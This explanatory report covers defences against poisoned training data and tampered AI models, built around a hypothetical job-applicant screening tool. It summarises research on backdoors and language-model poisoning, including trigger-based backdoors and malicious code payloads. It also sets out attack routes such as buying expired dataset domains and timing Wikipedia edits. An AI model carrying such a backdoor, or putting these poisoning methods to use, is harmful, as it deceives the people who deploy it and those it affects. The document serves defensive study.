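# Provenance records, training-data audits and model registries as defences against poisoned data and tampered AI models

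## From training data to a deployed model, and what each control records

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. Very few organisations produce everything that goes into such a file themselves. Most take text or images from the web, buy datasets, download a model that someone else has trained, and run everything on open-source software that others maintain. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, uses the term "machine learning supply chain" for the whole process, from collecting a dataset through training and evaluation to offering the finished model as a service.

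A person who slips altered examples into a dataset, or alters the weights of a popular free model, can influence products made by companies they have never dealt with. Organisations defend themselves by recording where data and models came from, inspecting the data, and deciding in advance which models their staff may use. Each control catches only some kinds of tampering, and which kinds depends on what goes into a model and who handles it along the way.

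### An applicant-screening tool

A hypothetical firm wants software to sort job applications. Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much, so the firm takes a base model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish models. The base model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The firm then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. The dataset contains 200,000 past job applications and the decision that recruiters made on each. The firm has 140,000 of them in its own archive and buys the other 60,000 from a data broker.

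A full list of what enters the tool is a good deal longer:

- the base model's weights, which another company trained on data that the firm has never seen
- the small files that travel with the weights, among them the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and the chat template, which sets the fixed wording around each input
- the firm's own 140,000 applications, every one of them the work of an outsider
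- the broker's 60,000 applications, from sources that the firm may not know
- the labels, meaning the "interview" or "reject" on each application, from the firm's recruiters or from whoever labelled the broker's stock
- the scripts that clean the applications and set some aside for testing
- the training framework, its libraries, the drivers for the processors, and the container image (a ready-made software environment) that holds them
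- the compressed copy of the finished model that the firm runs to save money, and the program that compressed it
- new applications and recruiters' decisions after launch, if the firm retrains on them

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects of the kind used to run AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which bring in 11,508 further packages, for a total of about 392 million lines of code. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe an attack in late 2022 in which a malicious package took the name of a PyTorch component, torchtriton, and sent users' files and settings to the attackers. Attacks on software dependencies call for ordinary software controls, such as signed packages and lockfiles that fix exact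 versions.

### Poisoned data, poisoned models and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides interference with training into data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples, and model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

The simplest data poisoning requires only wrong labels. Suppose an employee of the broker changes "reject" to "interview" on several hundred applications from graduates of one training college. A model trained on them will tend to favour that college. In model poisoning, someone might alter the base model's weights before the firm downloads it. The alteration can remain in the screening tool even if the firm's 200,000 applications contain no poisoned data.

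Either route can produce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, appears. A backdoored screening tool might rank candidates sensibly but send any application that contains the trigger, such as the name of an invented diploma, straight to the interview pile. NIST points out that an attacker needs control at two moments, to plant the trigger during training and to present it again once the model is in use. Presenting it can be hard with some systems, but it is easier with a screening tool, which reads whatever the public sends in.

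The classic demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), from New York University. The researchers took a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs and added copies with a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, on the sign. In one attack they labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained a detector on the mixture. When the added picture was a yellow square, the detector had an average accuracy of 89.3% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for one trained only on clean images, and it classified 90.3% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

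A buyer who tests a backdoored detector on ordinary images will find that it works well, because those images don't contain the trigger. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs did fall from 88.3% to 82.9%, but the researchers could see the drop only because they had a clean version of the same model for comparison, which a buyer normally lacks.

Retraining removed only part of the backdoor's effect. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign detector and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new detector classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a detector built on a clean US model. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other detector. The screening firm also adapts somebody else's model with its own data, but the parallel is loose because the Swedish retraining left the earlier layers untouched,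 while a firm may adjust every weight in its base model. Still, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reviews later work in which backdoors in language models survived several kinds of further training.

### Who can tamper at each stage

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach. Outsiders have no legitimate access and work through public data or other people's software. Insiders, such as the people who label data, corrupt material at its source. Intermediaries run the hubs or maintain the code libraries that files pass through. End users hold valid accounts on the finished system and misuse it. The paper divides a language model's life into 32 stages, but seven are enough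 to follow the screening tool.

Data collection is the stage most open to outsiders. A web crawler takes in whatever people have published. Large datasets are also sometimes split across many servers, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the piece it used to host. Reese and colleagues recount this tactic from a 2023 security conference talk. The screening firm is similarly exposed because applicants wrote every document in its archive. It also depends on the broker, who could add doctored applications or unknowingly buy them. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a data vendor may change its cleaning procedure without announcing a new version, which changes the buyer's dataset too.

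During cleaning and labelling, insiders such as annotators, engineers and contractors have the most influence over the data. An annotator can flip labels. Someone who controls a preprocessing library can do subtler damage, and Smith and Ingram give the example of a compromised library that truncates text. In the screening tool, such a library could cut off long applications before the work history, and the model would learn from the shortened versions.

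The firm cannot observe pre-training, the long first round of training that produces the base model. During pre-training, the model's producer, one of its employees or an intruder on its computers could plant a backdoor. As a possible example of insider sabotage, Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code, though little about the case is public.

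The base model may already carry a backdoor when fine-tuning starts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this risk as the key issue of the preparatory phase. The 200,000 applications may also contain poison. Downloading an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a base model, saves effort but adds another outside component. Cisco (2025) includes malicious adapters, label tampering and the manipulation of saved dataset snapshots in its taxonomy of supply-chain threats. An insider could swap a snapshot after the checks are over.

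Packaging converts the trained weights into a form that needs less memory and computing power to run, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A third party often does this and could alter the weights, the tokenizer or the chat template. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face. None recorded the full build environment (compiler, processor architecture, floating-point settings), even though a different environment can produce a different file from the same weights. An outsider with only the published record therefore cannot reliably recompute the file to check it. The obstacle is mainly poor record-keeping, since Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced 7 of 8 files from four of the repositories once they supplied the missing settings.

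An intruder can take over a publisher's account on the hub, or the hub's own servers, and replace files. An impostor can upload a tampered model under a name one letter away from a famous one, as researchers have demonstrated. Some uploads contain malicious code.

At deployment, a person with access to the serving system may be able to switch models without touching a model file. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing a routing rule can send live traffic to a different version of the model. Protections can also lapse at this stage because nobody applies them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but checking signatures on download is still manual. If the firm retrains on this year's applications, the text that applicants submit becomes training data for next year.

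How often this happens is uncertain. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers have not turned up in the wild, and that experiments applying the programme's detection methods to models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks. They also concede that examining weights works less well as a detection method on large models, and that large language models remain an unsolved problem. These results are somewhat reassuring about small models, but much less so about the kind of base model that the screening firm downloads.

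### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash. The firm can hash the broker's delivery on the day it arrives and again just before training. If someone has changed one "reject" to "interview" in the meantime, the two hashes will differ.

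A hash helps only if someone checks the file against it and has reason to trust it. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, which held 39 models. One model's posted hash did not match its file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated it and forgotten to change the hash. They also found 22 entries with no hash. An attacker who edited the Zoo's wiki could also have posted a backdoored model with a matching hash.

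A digital signature ties the hash to a key or identity. The publisher of the base model signs the file's hash with a secret key, and the firm checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who replaces both the model and the posted hash cannot produce the publisher's signature without the secret key. Gu and colleagues therefore recommended that repositories require signatures.

### What each control stores

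A provenance record shows where a dataset or model came from, who did what to it, and when. For the broker's data, it would give the broker's name, the delivery date, the hash of the files and every later filtering step. For the trained model, it would give the base model, the dataset version, the training settings and the machines. The firm has to write this record at the time. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that nobody can reconstruct a training history afterwards, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights.

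Software developers use a more formal kind of provenance record. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists its contents as the builder's identity, the build instructions, parameters and environment variables, and hashes of the dependencies. A signed statement of this sort is called an attestation. A bill of materials is a narrower, machine-readable list of a system's components, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that it does not record which site distributed them. Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can tamper with provenance records and forge bills of materials.

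Data auditors inspect a dataset's sources and contents for errors or tampering. They record the version they examined, the tests they ran, the items they flagged and what the firm did about those items. An audit of the screening data might show that 300 of the broker's applications share a paragraph word for word. The provenance record for the same delivery could be complete and accurate but not show the repeated paragraph.

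A model registry is the firm's internal catalogue of the models and versions approved for use. Cesarano and Monperrus also apply the term to the public Hugging Face Hub, but the distinction matters because anyone can publish on a hub, whereas the firm decides what enters its own registry. The entry for the screening tool would hold its version and hash, links to its provenance record and test results, the approver's name, and whether it is live.

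### Three questions about a file

Somebody about to install a model has to find out three separate things: whether the file is the one the publisher released, who made the model and how, and whether it is harmless.

Comparing a file's hash with a trustworthy published hash shows whether the file is the published one. A signature identifies who released it, and a truthful provenance record describes how they made it. None of these controls shows how the model will behave, and the publisher who signed it may not know either. An engineer can work out what a script does by reading it, but Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its contents.

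Liu and Tsai observe that a dishonest quantiser can validly sign its own backdoored file. They also consider a stronger check, in which an outsider recomputes the compressed file from the original weights and compares it byte for byte with the published one. Under the right build settings, this exposes tampering during compression, but it does not detect original weights that were already malicious, because the two files would still match.

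A model's maker may also be the victim of an attack. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model there. The model carries a valid attestation because the legitimate system issued it. Repeating the training on clean machines and comparing hashes would not expose the fraud, since even untampered runs produce different hashes.

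Data can also be poisoned when everyone who handles the files is honest and none of them has been hacked. Suppose an employer received a few hundred doctored applications and later sold its archive to the broker in good faith. The broker signs the delivery, the firm's hash matches, and every entry in its provenance record is correct, but the 60,000 applications still contain the poison. To find it, the firm has to examine the applications or give the trained model a more thorough test than the accuracy check that failed to detect the altered stop signs.

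## How little poisoned data an attacker needs

How hard that search is depends partly on how many doctored applications an attacker has to plant. Researchers used to express this number as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were somewhat protected by their size. Bigger models train on more text, so even a small percentage would be a lot for an attacker to write and place.

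### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the ratio earlier research had recommended. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and trained each combination of model size, data quantity and number of poisoned documents three times.

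The crude backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish when it encountered a set phrase, the trigger. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so random words score high. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

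The results differed between model sizes. A chart in Anthropic's account of the study shows that, with 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model acquired the backdoor last and ended at a rise of about 240, while the larger models ended at roughly 400 to 500. The smallest model showed the weakest effect even though it had the least clean data to dilute the poison. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves largely overlap.

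The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data they made up and how many documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1%, the share Zhang and colleagues used in a 2024 poisoning experiment.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
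| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Zhang and colleagues' 0.1% was never proven to be a minimum, but the last column shows how an attack that requires a fixed percentage of the training data gets harder as models grow. If the attack requires a fixed number of documents instead, the attacker's work stays the same. It may even get easier, because a larger collection draws on more sources, which gives the attacker more places to plant the 250 documents.

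Souly and colleagues checked the result on a different behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Each example was less effective when many were packed close together. Training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of examples, and the researchers suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate adjustments, but they leave that explanation for others to test.

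These results cover only simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to carry out a complex data-theft scheme. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making the page longer.

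### The count in fine-tuning

The screening firm doesn't pre-train models, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to its situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They mixed the poison with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, and the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor in the attack's success. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when given a trigger. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

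Larger datasets did make attacks slightly less successful. For the Llama experiments, the researchers fitted the formula ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β), where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β rises, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate climbs towards 86%. By this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate in a dataset of 100,000 examples as in one of 1,000. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one is not a reliable way to predict exactly how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

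Training settings mattered more. The learning rate controls how far each batch of examples shifts a model's weights. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5 German experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. An outsider who plants data usually cannot control this setting.

Attacks commonly use only tens of poisoned samples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, reports that in earlier experiments a small number of poisoned samples, often less than 1% of the data, tended to determine whether an attack worked.

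If the screening tool behaved like GPT-3.5, 90 doctored applications, or 0.045% of the 200,000, might be enough. If all 90 were in the broker's delivery of 60,000, a recruiter who read 500 applications from that delivery at random would see fewer than one doctored application on average. The comparison is rough, because learning to answer "interview" when an invented diploma appears may take more or fewer examples than learning to switch to German.

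### What later clean training does

A firm that downloads a base model trains it further, which could weaken a backdoor in it. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack's success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to say why. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate more. When they gave Llama all its poisoned examples at the start, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the rate close to zero.

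They also took the models that switched to German and fine-tuned them against this behaviour, using German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's effect without eliminating it, and for Pythia the success rate fell almost to zero. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. The screening firm would not know whether its base model favoured an invented diploma or something else.

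The study leaves open whether a pre-training backdoor would survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived two kinds of further training, while backdoors for bypassing safety rules mostly did not. Another team found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but it had not planted them during pre-training.

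*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows poison through more of the training process. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data to influence how a model acts as an agent, for instance when carrying out a task on a computer's command line. They then trained the models in three further stages: on example answers, on preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning. In one test on the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, a rare string placed at a random position triggered the planted behaviour 3.1% of the time after pre-training and 1.3% after the last stage. The reported ranges for both figures include zero, so this test is weak evidence that the backdoor survived at that size. Because the researchers poisoned a fixed percentage of the data, the experiment also does not show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents can plant complex behaviour,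 a question Souly and colleagues left open.

### Poison that needs no trigger

An attacker may want to change a model's ordinary answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. When they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, the resulting models became more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. According to a news report, reposted as Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 7% of answers were harmful at the same poisoning rate. These figures may not conflict, since the first is an increase and the second is a level, but both describe a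 modest effect.

According to the same news report, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on all five standard medical benchmarks the researchers tried, so the tests did not reveal the poisoning. A benchmark of this kind checks whether a model can pick the right answer to set questions, and a model may do that while giving bad advice in free text.

Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the established relations between them, and flagging claims that the graph doesn't support. According to the review, this method caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The check works however the poison got in, but it relies on an independent store of accepted facts, and none exists for deciding which applicants deserve an interview.

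The study's cost estimate assumes that a fixed percentage of the data is poisoned. For a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the researchers calculated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 to generate. At 500 tokens an article, that is 0.001% of the data. Far fewer might be enough if the number needed is fixed, as Souly and colleagues found for triggered backdoors, but misinformation may work differently. An unusual trigger appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so few clean examples contradict the poison, whereas a false claim about a common medicine competes with every accurate page on the subject.

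*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some support to this distinction. It describes models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters trained on data containing comments that promoted one of two rival entities. Without poison, the smallest model preferred the promoted entity 55.3% of the time. That rose to 58.3% with poison in 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% with 0.01% and 73.9% with 0.1%. These figures show no point at which adding more poison stopped increasing the effect. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, removed much of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while models of 709 million parameters and above kept less than 15%.

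*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies the question with mathematics and further training runs, and derives different scaling rules for different regimes. Its experiments add gibberish and language switching at set rates and measure how well the models predict clean text. This measures general damage, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. The distinction matters to the screening firm because extra honest applications might dilute a few hundred wrong labels that favour one training college, but would probably do little against a backdoor tied to a diploma that no honest applicant mentions.

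### Ten examples for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model with far fewer examples than Souly and colleagues had used. Digital Trends reports that she first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then tried to add a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

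The number ten is hard to generalise because the report doesn't name the model or say what triggered the flaw, how many clean examples accompanied the ten, or how often she repeated the test. She also ran the fine-tuning herself, so she could choose the learning rate, the order of the data and the number of passes over it. Someone who slips doctored applications into a broker's stock controls none of these. Her test is therefore better evidence of the risk of downloading a model that a stranger has modified than of the risk from the 60,000 purchased applications.

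A researcher at another security firm supports her on that narrower point. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how he modified several open-weight models to insert a potentially malicious payload whenever someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Modifying each model took one graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours. The models inserted the payload in every kernel change he requested and behaved normally on all the other tasks he tried. Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject, and neither test involved planting data in anyone else's training set.

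Tampering of this kind also has to reach a victim. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blogger's reply to the company, points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so people whose systems load only the original release are unaffected. The screening firm would be exposed if it downloaded the altered copy by mistake or chose it because it was advertised as an improvement. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges, as Reese and colleagues do, that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

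## Recording where training data came from

If 90 doctored applications among 200,000 can be enough to plant a backdoor, the firm needs to know where each application came from and whether anyone has changed it since. It can track both with a manifest, which is a list of files with the hash of each, plus a description of the sources and a log of later changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into 64 characters, so the hashes of all 200,000 applications take up only about 13 megabytes.

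### Building the manifest

The main official guidance is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The accompanying notice, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), is addressed mainly to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but a private employer can follow most of the same advice. For the screening firm, the procedure would look like this:

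1. List the sources. The firm's own applications may have arrived through a careers website, a shared mailbox and a recruitment system that it has since replaced. The broker's may come from dozens of employers.
2. Take a snapshot. The firm copies the data to storage where nobody can edit it, because a live recruitment database changes every day.
3. Hash every item. Each hash covers an application together with its label.
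4. Combine the hashes into one value for the whole dataset, usually with a Merkle tree.
5. Sign the manifest, including the combined value, the date and the description of the sources. The same kinds of tools that publishers use to sign models will do.
6. Log every transformation. If a script removes duplicates, the log entry gives the script's version, who ran it, and the number of applications and the combined value before and after.
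7. Restrict who can write. Nobody who can edit the data should also be able to edit the log.

The agencies recommend keeping the log in a signed database that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. Whoever changes an item signs the new version, and the database stores it next to the original. Before each training run, the firm checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the firm abandons the run and audits the whole database. The agencies accept that an organisation may need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with a log that only grows. One solution is to delete an old application but keep its hash.

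### How a Merkle tree works

Take a dataset of four applications, A, B, C and D. The firm hashes each one, which gives h(A), h(B), h(C) and h(D). It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

h(AB) = hash of h(A) followed by h(B)
h(CD) = hash of h(C) followed by h(D)

Finally, it joins h(AB) and h(CD) and hashes them to get the root, the single value for the dataset.

Suppose someone changes the label on application C. This changes h(C), and therefore h(CD) and the root. To find the altered application, the firm recomputes the tree and compares it with the stored one from the top down. The roots differ. On the next level, h(AB) matches, which clears A and B, but h(CD) does not. One level below h(CD), only h(C) differs. For 200,000 applications, the tree has 18 levels below the root, so the firm can trace a single change in 18 steps.

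A Merkle tree also lets the holder of a dataset prove that a record belongs to it without handing over the other records. To prove that C belongs, the holder supplies C, h(D) and h(AB). Anyone can then compute h(C), h(CD) and the root, and compare that root with the signed one. In a dataset of 60,000 applications, the proof for one application takes 16 hashes.

### What to write down about each source

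The manifest also needs to describe each source. Bobbit says in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* that an organisation needs to know who is responsible for its data, what has happened to it and how people are using it. She is an engineer at Cisco and co-chairs a standards committee on the subject.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published a list of details that should accompany a dataset. The trade publication CMSWire reports that version 1.0.0 has 22 fields in three groups. The "source" fields include the dataset's name, web address, issuer and description. The "provenance" fields include the data's geographical origin, its format, the date of issue and the period when it was generated. The "use" fields cover what the data is for.

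According to the CDP Institute, the standards require the name of the legal entity that created the data, even when another organisation issues the dataset. For the broker's delivery, the firm would therefore have to name both the broker and the employers who originally received the 60,000 applications.

OASIS, a standards organisation, is developing a formal version. Its *Call for Participation* lists Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat among the companies that proposed the committee, and describes tags down to the level of databases, tables and columns. If the broker has merged 30 employers' archives into one table, the firm also needs to know the origin of each row, which an extra column of employer codes could record. The standard was still a draft in the spring of 2026, when OASIS asked for public comments by 12 June in its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata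 Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

People enter most of these details by hand, and they can make mistakes or lie. The NSA and its partners warn that an attacker may also alter the descriptions, which is a reason to sign them along with the hashes. The signature then shows what the broker claimed on the day of delivery, but not whether the claim was true.

### Content that changes after someone lists it

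The best evidence of what hashing can do comes from datasets of web images, many of which are only lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, consists of 408 million web addresses, each with a caption, and users download the images from the original sites. Maintainers avoid distributing the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines what an attacker could achieve by buying the expired domains on such a list and putting different images at the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the maintainer saw one image and later users receive another.

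At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets studied for less than $60 a year by buying expired domains. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of celebrity photographs. Older datasets tended to have more expired domains, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting links.

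To find out whether anyone still downloaded these images, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error message to every image request, and logged the traffic. They counted a download only if one internet address had requested at least 90% of the dataset's links to their domains. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

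To measure the effect, they replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions alone because a domain's owner cannot change them. In one test, they tried to make the model assign a chosen image to the wrong category, and succeeded for 60% of ten targets. In another, they tried to make a safety filter classify a harmless image as unsafe, and succeeded for about 90%.

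Dataset maintainers can stop split-view poisoning by publishing the hash of every image as it was when the link went on the list. The user's download program then discards any image with a different hash. However, this also discards a lot of good data. When Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of the dataset CC3M with a fresh download from 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. The researchers looked for larger domains in CC3M that had changed both owner and content, and found only one, where every image request returned an advertisement.

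A perceptual hash usually still matches after small changes to an image, so using one would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. The screening firm avoids this trade-off because it stores the applications itself. Old applications shouldn't change, so the firm should investigate any unexplained mismatch.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live pages for training data, and instead publishes regular copies of the whole encyclopedia. Copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and goes through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. If a vandal edits the article shortly before then, the edit stays in the published copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live page an hour later.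 The researchers call this frontrunning.

The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of editing history that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they analysed, with a maximum of 25.3%. These figures probably overstate the damage an attacker would do, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

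Hashing the published copy would not help, because the malicious edit is already in it when Wikipedia computes the hash, so the poisoned copy would pass the check. The researchers propose two defences that act before publication. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would force an attacker to keep an edit in place all day. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90%, of articles from a single malicious edit. Or Wikipedia could hold the copy back and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors reverse in time from 50% to 90%. Neither method catches a subtle edit that looks reasonable to a moderator, and attackers could choose articles that few people watch.

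The screening firm would face a similar problem if it retrained its tool on new applications at the start of every month. Someone who knew the schedule could send in fake applications the day before. If the firm kept each application out of the training data until a recruiter had dealt with the candidate, staff would have time to notice that the candidate didn't exist.

### What dataset maintainers do in practice

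Before the researchers contacted the maintainers, only two of the ten datasets had cryptographic hashes of the images, and hardly anyone used them. For each of those two datasets, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked the hashes. A release of LAION-5B had hashes of the web addresses and captions, which left the images unprotected. The screening firm would make a similar mistake if it hashed the applications without their labels.

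By the time the paper appeared at a 2024 IEEE security conference, six of the ten datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four from LAION) had SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers had also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Users have to switch the check on, and the researchers acknowledge that many prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots, and in May 2025 the NSA and its partners still described them as taken twice a month at known times.

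The conference's reviewers objected that the split-view attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. Their reply matters more than the attack's lack of novelty to anyone deciding whether to train on such a dataset.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 44 collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets that experts had selected because they were widely used. People annotated each dataset's identity, characteristics and provenance, partly with the help of software. The need for this work suggests that these popular datasets did not come with reliable records. However, the audit dealt mainly with legal and attribution problems, and a properly licensed dataset can still contain poisoned data.

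### Poison in the first snapshot

A manifest protects data only after it is first hashed, so it would not reveal doctored applications already in an archive that an employer sold in good faith. The defence against split-view poisoning has the same limit, because it assumes that the maintainer's original list was honest and the original images were clean.

Crawls of the open web don't even have a trusted first version. The NSA and its partners suggest accepting information only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. They advise organisations without the resources to check crawled data to avoid it for now. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet outside datasets and models.

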